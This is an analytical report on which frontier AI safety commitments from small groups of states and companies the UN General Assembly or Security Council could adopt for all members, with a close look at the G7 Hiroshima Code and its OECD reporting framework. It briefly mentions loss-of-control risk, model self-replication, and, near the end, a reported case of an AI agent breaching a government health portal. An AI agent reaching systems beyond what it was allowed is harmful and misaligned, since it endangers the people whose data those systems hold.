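# Which frontier AI commitments made by small groups could the United Nations make universal?

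## The clubs, their commitments and the powers of the United Nations

Frontier AI commonly means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the promises that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul, similarly defines it as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that equal or surpass the best in existence. A rule on frontier AI therefore covers different models from one year to the next, even if its wording stays the same.

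Governments and companies have written mainly about two kinds of risk from frontier AI models. One is misuse, where someone uses a model to build a weapon or break into computer systems and could not have done so without it. The other is loss of control, where a model acts against its developers' intentions and they fail to notice or stop it. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 states and the European Union singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The G7 governments were more specific in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). They want developers to check whether a model lowers the barrier to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,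 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or might copy itself or train other models.

### Five candidates for universal adoption

Small groups wrote most of the commitments on these risks. A club is a group of states or companies that chooses its own members and writes rules for them. The work of five clubs could plausibly go before the 193 members of the United Nations.

The oldest is the Hiroshima Code, which the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada, together with the European Union) released on 30 October 2023 (Crouse, 2023, *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*). It lists 11 voluntary actions for organizations that develop advanced AI, including testing before release and watermarking AI-generated content. Each jurisdiction may carry them out in its own way.

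Two days later, governments met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They committed to identifying shared risks and basing national policies on them, but the wording is loose enough that each government judges its own performance.

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They promised to publish thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies had joined by March 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) put the number of companies with a published safety policy at twelve.

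The fourth candidate is more a practice than a text. In November 2024, government testing bodies from nine states and the European Union formed a network, which they renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) in December 2025 (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). They have jointly tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages and how AI agents behave in fraud and cybersecurity tasks. In 2026 they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, summarized in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

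The last clubs are the coalitions that control AI chips, the specialized processors used to train and run frontier models. The largest is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counted 24 signatories by August 2026. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that ten Pax Silica participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026 and agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology.

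These commitments bind different parties, which may be companies, states or international bodies. The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments bind companies and other developers, while the Bletchley Declaration and the San Francisco Declaration bind states. The Network's members mostly offer methods that evaluators can choose whether to use. The difference matters at the UN because only states can be members, and the United Nations Charter directs both recommendations and binding decisions to them. A UN resolution can endorse what OpenAI or Alibaba ought to do, but a government has to impose any legal duty on the company.

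### What the General Assembly can do

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly. Article 10 of the UN Charter allows the Assembly to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it to the members, the Security Council or both. Members have no legal duty to follow these recommendations.

The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN itself. It approves the organization's budget and divides the cost among the members under Article 17, and it can create subsidiary bodies under Article 22. An Assembly majority can therefore set up and fund a body to study tests of AI models, though it cannot require any company to run them.

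A member state, the sponsor, writes a draft resolution, looks for co-sponsors and then tables the draft, meaning that it formally submits it under an item on the General Assembly's agenda. The UN Secretariat translates the draft into the six official languages and circulates it, normally at least a day before the Assembly acts on it. Drafts on most agenda items go first to one of six Main Committees, which debate them and recommend them to the full Assembly, the plenary. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, the First Committee handles disarmament and international security, the Second economic and financial questions, and the Third social, humanitarian and cultural ones. An AI text could fit any of the three, so the sponsor's choice of agenda item determines which diplomats negotiate it and whether they treat it as a matter of weapons, development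 or rights. If carrying out the resolution would cost money, the Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, must have a chance to state the effect on the budget before the Assembly votes.

Some draft resolutions go to the UN General Assembly without passing through a committee first. The Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the UN's Scientific Panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, "without reference to a Main Committee". This route has been used for AI, but that resolution imposed no safety duties on anyone.

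Article 18 requires a two-thirds majority for votes on "important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security, and a simple majority for most others. A sponsor who presents frontier AI as a threat to peace may therefore raise the majority the text needs. Only yes and no votes count. If all 193 members vote yes or no, a simple majority is 97 and two thirds is 129; if 40 abstain, the figures fall to 77 and 102.

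However, members adopt roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions by consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for student simulations. Consensus means that no member asks for a vote. A state that dislikes part of a text can let it pass and then explain its reservations for the record. But if one state requests a vote, there is no consensus, even if the other 192 agree. The Assembly adopted the resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025.

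### What the Security Council can do

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members, including the 178 without a seat on the Council, agree "to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". These decisions bind states under international law without a new treaty or parliamentary ratification, although governments may still need domestic laws to carry them out.

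The strongest of these decisions rest on Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council first determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then decide on measures to maintain or restore peace, either short of force under Article 41, such as a partial or complete cut in economic relations, or with armed force under Article 42. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council has wide room to decide whether the spread of a dangerous AI capability is one. The Council made a comparable judgment about weapons of mass destruction in 2004, when Resolution 1540 obliged all states to keep them from non-state actors.

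Governments are likely to object that licensing their own AI companies is a domestic matter. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

The voting rule in Article 27 limits this power. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, including the concurring votes of the five permanent members, so any of the five can veto it by voting no. By long practice an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member that dislikes a text can let it through without supporting it. The five also need the votes of at least four elected members to pass a decision, and any seven members can block a draft without a veto by withholding their votes.

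Article 12 also bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute or situation while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks for them. This rule would rarely affect general principles for AI, but it might block a resolution on a single serious AI incident.

### Why universality attracts and worries governments

Most states belong to none of the clubs. The Bletchley Declaration has the widest membership of the five candidates, with 29 states and the European Union since New Zealand joined in October 2024. Even if the Union's signature counts for all 27 of its members, the clubs of states together include only about sixty of the UN's 193 members. The other 130 or so had no part in writing the texts. Their absence is partly a matter of fairness because, as IT-Online reported from the opening of the Global Dialogue, the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have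 had the least say in how others design the rules.

There is also a practical argument for universal commitments, since a developer can release a model in one country and users can do harm with it in another. At Bletchley, governments described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". Non-members can also create gaps in a club's rules without intending to. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that, on the day of the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department released a rule meant to keep companies headquartered in China from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The United States would have little need for such a rule if every state that hosts data centres applied the same controls.

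The value of wide membership depends on the duty, though. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's Scientific Panel found that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%. A duty to test frontier models before release would fall almost entirely on developers in those two countries, so the consent of the other 191 members would add little for now. Their consent would matter much more for a promise not to host developers who move abroad to escape regulation, or for a ban on smuggling chips, because a single state that allows either practice can defeat the rule against it.

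Adding more parties could weaken the terms of a commitment. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to how delegations reach decisions, explains how. A single delegation can block consensus by formally objecting, and many use that power to extract concessions. Sponsors who want everyone on board soften the wording. The possibility of a vote limits this, since a state that presses a minority view too far may be outvoted and lose the concessions it had won. Yet states that did not vote for a resolution are less likely to carry it out. This would be a serious weakness in a frontier AI resolution passed over the objections of the United States and China, which host nine tenths of the computing power in the Panel's figures.

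Negotiators may also change a text's focus. The written consultations before the Global Dialogue drew more than 1,500 submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. A safety text that needs developing countries' votes will probably have to offer them something on capacity-building, which could win the text real support or displace its original purpose.

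The clubs' own texts give some support to the worry that broader groups agree to weaker commitments. The Bletchley governments, which included China, India and Saudi Arabia, agreed to policies "as appropriate" and in line with "national circumstances", whereas the Seoul companies accepted a condition under which they would not build a model at all. The comparison is rough, because companies can revise a voluntary promise by themselves and may therefore promise more.

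A sponsor also cannot count on the goodwill of the strongest states. Inquirer Plus reported that a US delegate said Washington "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. China opposes what it regards as closed groupings. The remaining questions are which of the five texts the United Nations could make universal, by which legal act, how much of its content would be lost, and which states would object.

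## What it means to make a club text universal, and when that strengthens it

Universalization means making a club's text or practice apply to all 193 UN members, or getting all of them to accept it. A UN body can do several things with a text that someone else wrote, and commentators tend to call all of them endorsement. In June 2019, G20 ministers supported one half of the OECD's recommendations on AI and only took note of the other, but *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists this as an "Endorsement of OECD Recommendations on AI".

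### Four acts and the verbs that mark them

Taking note is the weakest act. The General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001), adopted as decision 55/488 on 7 September, states that both phrases are "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". A sponsor who secures only this wording puts the club's text on the UN record without gaining anyone's agreement to it.

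A UN body endorses a text by name when it approves or recommends the text without making it binding, usually with the verb "endorses" or "urges" followed by the title. Outside AI, for example, the Security Council did this with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Resolution 1617, which the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Sanctions Against Al-Qaida, Taliban* (2005) reproduces in full, "strongly urges all Member States to implement" them. The standards still belonged to the FATF, which welcomed the decision after its October plenary in Paris, according to Agence Europe's *FATF welcomes UN resolution* (2005).

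When a UN body restates a club's ideas, it uses its own words and usually doesn't name the club. The verbs may be mild, such as "encourages" or "calls upon", but they introduce a list of actions rather than the title of the club's text. The UN controls this wording, so later changes to the club's text don't affect it.

To impose a duty, a body with the power to bind states must use the verb "decides". Resolution 1617 does this too. In its first paragraph, the Council "decides that all States shall" freeze the funds of people on its Al-Qaida and Taliban list, bar them from entry and cut off their arms supplies. The Council adopted the whole resolution unanimously under Chapter VII, but the paragraph on the FATF standards created no duty. The Council gave states a checklist for reporting on the sanctions and had a team of up to eight experts write three reports on how states applied them. It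 arranged nothing comparable for the FATF standards. A year earlier, in Resolution 1540, the Council had used "decides" for general rules on weapons.

The General Assembly can treat the same text differently in different parts of one resolution. In the preamble of its March 2024 resolution on AI, it took note of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and in paragraph 9 it encouraged companies to act in line with them. To know what a government accepted, readers have to check the verb in each paragraph.

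All four acts differ from enlarging the club, where more states sign the original text and its owners stay in charge. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, has done this with its AI principles. According to an OECD presentation, 42 countries signed up in May 2019, six of them from outside the organization. By May 2024 the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union. New adherents accept the text as it stands, and the OECD Council decides on any revision. The G7 has similarly brought more countries into the Hiroshima process through a Friends Group. Enlargement protects the wording, but it is slow. The OECD principles gained four states in five years, and at that rate the rest of the UN's members would need well over a century to join.

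### A test with five properties

Whether UN adoption strengthens a text depends on what "strong" means. The five-property test measures each kind of strength in a way readers can check against the documents.

| Property | Definition | Observable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The states that accept the text and the developers they can regulate | Number of accepting states out of 193, and whether they include the hosts of frontier developers |
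| Precision | How far two honest readers would agree on whether someone has complied | Clauses that name an actor, an action and a limit or deadline, against qualifiers such as "as appropriate" |
| Legal force | What the law requires of a state that accepts the text | The operative verb and the powers of the body that adopted it |
| Monitoring | Whether anyone besides the party that owes the duty checks performance | A named body, a reporting date and published findings |
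| Ease of revision | How quickly the text can follow the technology | Who can amend it, how many must agree, and the time between revisions |

How much each of the five matters depends on the duty, so adding them up would be a mistake. Reach matters most for a promise not to shelter chip smugglers. A promise to test models for dangerous capabilities needs precision, since a developer can satisfy a vague testing duty with almost any test.

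The same UN resolution can also raise the standard in one country and lower it in another, depending on what each has already committed to. Even a weak text adds something for a state outside every club, because that state has no commitment at all. A club member already has a stronger commitment, and it loses something only if its government starts to treat the UN version as a replacement.

### Why adoption might strengthen a text

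The argument in favour runs as follows.

1. Governments follow rules more readily if they had a chance to accept them, and roughly 130 UN members had no part in writing the club texts.
2. A UN decision gives every government that chance.
3. Legislators in countries with few AI specialists need a starting text for national law, and they can defend a UN text at home more easily than one from the G7.
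4. Adoption therefore brings the club's content into the law of more countries.

The second step is open to criticism because, under consensus, a government "accepts" a text by not asking for a vote, which is poor evidence that it intends to act. The third step is more persuasive, but it works only for a precise text, because legislators can copy a definition or a risk threshold into a bill but can do very little with an encouragement to take effective measures.

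A club text may also become a baseline for national law without UN adoption. The OECD concluded in a 2024 review that its principles had become a significant reference for governments writing AI policy. The OECD was reviewing its own work, so the finding deserves some caution, but it suggests that clear drafting and practical guidance can achieve some of what supporters expect from UN legitimacy. The case for UN adoption is probably strongest for states that would distrust the same content under an OECD or G7 label.

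### Why adoption might weaken it

The opposing argument also has four steps.

1. Sponsors who want consensus give way to objectors, so the UN version comes out vaguer than the club's.
2. The club loses control of revision, because changing the UN version means going back to 193 governments, while developers release new models every few months.
3. A government can point to its acceptance as proof of responsible conduct, and a vague text without monitoring gives critics no way to show otherwise.
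4. Officials and companies come to treat the weaker version as the standard, and the stricter one loses its influence.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which does not follow from the other three. An Assembly resolution does not repeal existing commitments, so G7 governments could go on asking their developers to follow the Hiroshima Code in full after the Assembly had adopted something looser. The worry that a looser text would give governments cover is more serious for a government that already has a strict commitment and would like an easier one. It is less serious for a government that has accepted nothing, because its critics have no promise to quote in the first place.

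Endorsement by name also avoids much of the dilution, since the UN body recommends the club's own wording and the club can keep revising it. But the Assembly has to decide whether its endorsement covers future amendments. Governments outside the club are unlikely to accept that, because they would be agreeing in advance to changes they have no vote on. A sponsor will therefore usually have to settle for endorsement of the text as it stood on a particular date, which will become outdated as the club revises it.

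### From the OECD to the G20

The OECD's AI principles have already spread beyond their original signatories. The OECD Council adopted them on 22 May 2019 in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Within three weeks, ministers of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, attached them to a joint statement as the "G20 AI Principles". The G20 is itself a club, so this did not make the principles universal, but it did extend them to six countries that had not signed the OECD text: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

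Comparing the OECD's text with the annex to the ministers' statement, G20 (2019), shows where the changes fell.

| Clause | OECD, May 2019 | G20, June 2019 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five principles for AI developers and users | Governments and "AI actors" should "promote and implement" them | The G20 "supports" them | Wording kept, call to implement dropped |
| Five recommendations on national policy | Governments should "implement" them | The G20 "takes note of" them | Wording kept, approval dropped |
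| Definitions of five terms, including "AI system" | Included | Absent | Dropped |
| Instruction to read the principles as a whole | Included | Absent | Dropped |
| Monitoring | A committee monitors implementation and reports within five years | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Legal status | Not legally binding, but adherents should do their best | "Non-binding" | Softened |

The ministers left the principles almost unchanged, apart from American spelling. They even kept the line that AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", although the group included Chinese and Russian ministers. This counts against the simple version of the dilution argument, that wider membership always produces vaguer wording. The ministers instead weakened the verbs in the text around the principles. A government gives up little by leaving "democratic values" in a principle that it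 merely supports and that is addressed to undefined "AI actors".

G20 ministers later went beyond taking note of the principles. In a text carried in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, they supported both halves. Each committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", and they attached examples of national policies. Taking note can thus be a first step toward endorsement, although nobody gained the power to check what any member did.

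The G20 did not keep up with the OECD's revisions. In November 2023 the OECD changed its definition of an AI system to cover generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In May 2024 it added a clause that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. This clause is the part of the OECD text most relevant to loss of control, and the G20's 2019 annex has no equivalent. In September 2025 the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), from a task force meeting in Cape Town, still referred to the principles "adopted in 2019". G20 leaders reaffirmed the G20 principles that November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025). By then the OECD had replaced the version on which the G20 principles were based.

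But a club that keeps full control can also loosen its own rules. In 2019 the OECD told its committee to "monitor" implementation and to report within five years and "regularly thereafter". Since 2024 the committee only has to report, and after its next report it may wait up to ten years before reporting again.

On the five-property test, the move to the G20 increased reach but reduced legal force and monitoring. The text became slightly less precise without the definitions, and it no longer changed when the OECD original did. The move was a gain for the six newcomers, which had accepted nothing before. The OECD's own adherents lost nothing, because their fuller commitment stayed in place.

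### "Safe, secure and trustworthy" at the General Assembly

Resolution 78/265 is an example of restating. The United States led the negotiations and tabled the draft on 11 March 2024 with 54 co-sponsors, not including China or Russia. The United Nations recorded that the Assembly adopted it without a vote. By then it had more than 120 co-sponsors, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law. According to the note, the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed five months earlier.

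The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" came from an order about managing AI's risks, but it took on a much broader meaning at the UN, where it became largely a term about development. In the General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), it covers only systems "in the non-military domain", which must also be ethical, inclusive, protective of privacy and "sustainable development oriented". This change was hardly an accident, since the sponsors had tabled the draft under an agenda item on economic and social affairs.

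The order's main demands changed in a similar way:

- **Safety tests.** The order required developers of powerful AI systems to share their test results with the US government. The Assembly encouraged states to encourage "effective measures" for testing and reducing risks before deployment. Testing before release survived, while the duty on developers and the disclosure to a government disappeared.
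- **Standards.** The order told federal agencies to set standards and create tests. The Assembly asked states to facilitate "internationally interoperable" frameworks for training and testing, and named no agency to write them.
- **Deceptive content.** The order told agencies to establish standards and best practices against AI-enabled fraud and deception. The Assembly favoured watermarks or labels "where technically feasible and appropriate".

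All of these UN measures are in paragraph 6, a list of 17 items. The paragraph opens by encouraging states to act "where appropriate, in line with their national priorities and circumstances", so a government could do almost nothing and still argue that it had followed it.

The Assembly's resolution usefully supports channels for users and outside parties to report technical flaws, misuse and AI incidents after deployment. It also calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, which is firmer language than anything in the list on testing. But the resolution sets no threshold at which a developer should stop, and it does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It refers to "advanced" AI systems once, in a clause on sharing information.

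The Assembly's wording on values also differs from the G20's. It refers to "human rights and fundamental freedoms" but leaves out democratic values. The resolution took note of AI work by UN bodies but named neither the OECD nor the G7, even though the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that it built on earlier initiatives. Omitting the clubs' names probably made consensus easier, but it left states with no reference to the more detailed texts.

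Thomas-Greenfield said afterwards that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice", and the resolution's reach is as wide as any Assembly text can have. It is weak on precision and legal force, and it assigns no one to check what states or developers do. The Assembly could revise it at any session, but a sponsor would have to rebuild the consensus. One advantage of that stability is that the text remained after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025.

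### Texts that began inside the UN

Three months after the US-led resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), or resolution 78/311, on 1 July 2024. The United States supported it, and it had more than 140 co-sponsors, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The American Society of International Law reports that it promotes a fair business environment, as well as knowledge-sharing and funding for countries disadvantaged by the "AI divide". Like the US-led text, it excludes military uses. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report on the challenges that developing countries face, a modest form of follow-up that resolution 78/265 lacks.

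China wrote this text for a universal audience from the start, so there was no earlier club version to dilute. Activity has since moved from the UN to smaller groups, so a general UN mandate can evidently serve as a basis for new clubs. Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China had carried out the resolution by setting up a group of friends on AI capacity-building and publishing an action plan and a progress report. He also invited more states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China and 28 other states founded in July 2026.

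The Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In its provisions on AI, governments committed to promoting transparency and human oversight, and to helping developing countries build capacity. The Compact went further in one respect, because governments also agreed to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Assembly created both within a year. That promise was easy to verify and within the Assembly's own powers, whereas keeping a promise about AI developers depends on dozens of governments and companies.

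The first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, gives some idea of what a universal forum would do to a text about safety or rights today. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholars Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns compared the statements delegations submitted. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law. Neither the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, nor Japan's mentioned human rights, dignity or freedom. The scholars found little common ground on basic principles of governance and more on access to AI technology, which they considered the theme most likely to produce commitments.

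## Endorsing the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct in the General Assembly

Of the five club texts, the Hiroshima Code is probably the easiest to put before the General Assembly. It is eight pages long, and its stated aim, "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", is a phrase the Assembly has already adopted in Resolution 78/265. The Code also has a working system of company reports, which the resolution lacks. A sponsor could ask the Assembly to endorse the Code by name or to restate parts of it without mentioning the G7.

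### What the 11 actions cover

Only some of the Code deals with catastrophic risk.

| Action | What developers should do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test for risks and reduce them, before and after release | Mostly catastrophic risk |
| 2 | Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | Mostly catastrophic risk |
| 3 | Publish capabilities, limitations and test results for major releases | Both |
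| 4 | Share information on risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers | Mostly catastrophic risk |
| 5 | Adopt and disclose risk management policies | Both |
| 6 | Protect model weights, algorithms and servers | Mostly catastrophic risk |
| 7 | Watermark or label AI-generated content | Other matters |
| 8 | Invest in research on safety and on societal risks | Both |
| 9 | Build AI for climate, health and education | Other matters |
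| 10 | Help to write and use technical standards | Both |
| 11 | Protect personal data and intellectual property | Other matters |

Action 1 is the most detailed. Developers should use both their own testers and independent outsiders, work in secure environments, test at several points in a system's life and document what they did. The Code lists seven kinds of risk to look for: weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, control over critical infrastructure, chain reactions that could affect an entire city, social harms such as bias, and threats to democratic values and human rights.

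Under Action 6, developers should store model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) securely, limit access to them and watch for insider threats, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The Code sets no required level of security. Action 4 is looser still, since developers need only "work towards" reporting incidents, with no deadline and no named authority to receive the reports.

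The mixture could help a sponsor who needs developing countries' votes, because action 9 asks developers to support the UN's own Sustainable Development Goals.

### A voluntary code with democratic values in it

G7 leaders made few promises in the Code. In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they "welcome" it and call on developers to commit to applying it. The Code offers guidance while governments work on more lasting rules. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, classify it as soft law, meaning standards that can shape conduct but that nobody can enforce. They also found that it fits closely with AI regulation in the G7 countries. The Code therefore requires little of the G7, but a state outside the group would be endorsing a text built around other countries' policies.

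The sentence in the Code that a safety advocate would most want the UN to endorse is also the hardest to make universal. Under it, organizations "should not develop or deploy" advanced AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but it also rules out uses that "undermine democratic values". Under action 1, developers should look for threats to democratic values, and action 8 makes those values a research priority. If the Assembly endorses the Code by name, a government that dislikes the phrase cannot remove it.

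This would not necessarily prevent endorsement, since China and Russia accepted the phrase in the G20's AI principles. But the Assembly left it out of Resolution 78/265, which is the more relevant precedent. Human rights should be less of an obstacle, because that resolution already refers to them. China objects to closed groupings, so the G7's name would be a problem for it whatever the text contained.

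### How the reporting framework works

In 2024 the G7's digital working group called on the OECD to develop ways of monitoring how companies apply the Code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD then developed the reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that it piloted in mid-2024 and launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

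Under the OECD's rules, an organization can report only if it is based in an OECD member, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, a group of governments that now works jointly with the OECD) or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI. It must answer every question, attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD then publishes the report in full and lists the organization under the "HAIP Brand" (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process).

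The first version of the reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections, on topics from risk evaluation and information security to watermarking and research, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Many took the form "Does your organization do X?" and let the company decide how much to explain.

OECD staff check that an organization is eligible, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true, so a listing does not certify that a company complies with the Code. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* left this unchanged in 2026.

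The OECD can ask for extra reports between the annual ones, request supporting information that it will not publish, and delist an organization whose conduct does not match its report. Since its staff do not verify reports, they would presumably have to learn of a mismatch from journalists, regulators or researchers.

Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) separated the questions for model developers, application builders and companies that use other firms' systems, and updated them to cover AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Many questions now have both tick boxes and space for an explanation. The OECD wanted more small and medium-sized firms to take part. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, a French press report on the launch, called the first year's results modest.

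### Which developers report

The first round produced 25 reports in 2025. When version 2.0 came out, more than 50 organizations had pledged to use it. The OECD's public list shows 31 reports published on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. By the end of November, only about twenty of the organizations that had pledged had a new report on the list.

Much of the growth came from organizations that do not build frontier models. The 2026 reporters include RATP, the Paris public transport operator, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Most of the reports come from G7 countries, with 30 of the 35 from France, Japan, the United States, Canada and Germany. The list includes none from Italy or the United Kingdom, the other two G7 members, in either year.

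The record of the larger model developers is mixed:

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No, despite a pledge |
| Mistral AI | No | No, despite a pledge |
| Meta, xAI | No | No |
| Chinese developers | No | No |

The entry for Google is uncertain because the OECD's list includes a US report with no name attached. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* confirms Google's 2025 report, which also has no name attached.

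Even the regular participants have not kept to the 12-month rule. The OECD published reports from OpenAI and Anthropic in April 2025 and their next reports almost 18 months later, although the OECD was revising the questionnaire for part of that time.

Chinese companies could not have reported, because China meets none of the three eligibility conditions. Their absence matters for frontier risk. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, a US research firm, reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for 31. Only nine models had results published at or before launch. No major Chinese developer had published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together for a frontier text model.

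SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, and the Chinese developers may have run tests that they kept private. But even a questionnaire with unverified answers could provide missing information if Chinese companies were allowed to answer it and chose to.

### What the reports contain

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025) analyzed 20 of the first reports. In its announcement, the OECD (2025) wrote that many organizations were developing more sophisticated ways to find risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. According to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), larger developers tended to be better at assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and passed information to clients through contracts.

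Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the reports varied widely and attributed this partly to the unstructured form. He also noted that companies cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. This makes it hard to credit the Code with practices that companies may have adopted because of binding law.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices and ten also gave details of particular models, which made the reports hard to compare. Most companies did not distinguish their current practices from their plans. They described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other figures that would let an outsider judge the results.

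The study also criticized the companies that build the underlying models. Some described their policies at length but were vague about how they worked in practice, or answered with links to documents they could later change. The researchers concluded that companies under intense scrutiny may give less detail than smaller ones, despite having more staff to write the reports. Google, Microsoft and Amazon fund the Brookings Institution, which published the study, but there is little sign that their funding softened the findings.

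The framework has so far produced good evidence that companies have procedures, but much weaker evidence that the procedures work. Companies may still benefit from writing the reports. Bogen and colleagues found that writing them helped companies clarify who was responsible for what and find gaps in their own policies.

OECD staff have begun to publish results from version 2.0. *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026) introduced the 31 reports that organizations submitted between June and September. A fuller analysis will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027. *Governing agentic AI* (1 December 2026) found that 26 of the 31 organizations build or use AI agents. Twenty of these described specific ways to identify the risks of agents, but only eight assessed the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data and other systems it can reach.

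The last figure is low, given what agents have already done. In September 2026, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express. Tests of a model alone may miss this kind of harm because it depends on what the agent can connect to. The new questions at least make the gap visible, and the OECD added them without waiting for the G7 to amend the Code.

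### The Friends Group as a rival route

Japan has meanwhile tried to widen support for the Code outside the UN. In May 2024 Prime Minister Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions. The group had grown to 66 members by March 2026, when it met in Tokyo, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). About half of the members took part, and Brazil attended as an observer. A related Partners Community has 38 companies and organizations.

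The group has grown by about nine members a year, much faster than the OECD's principles have spread. At nine a year, it would need roughly 14 more years to include every UN member, but the remaining states are likely to be harder to recruit.

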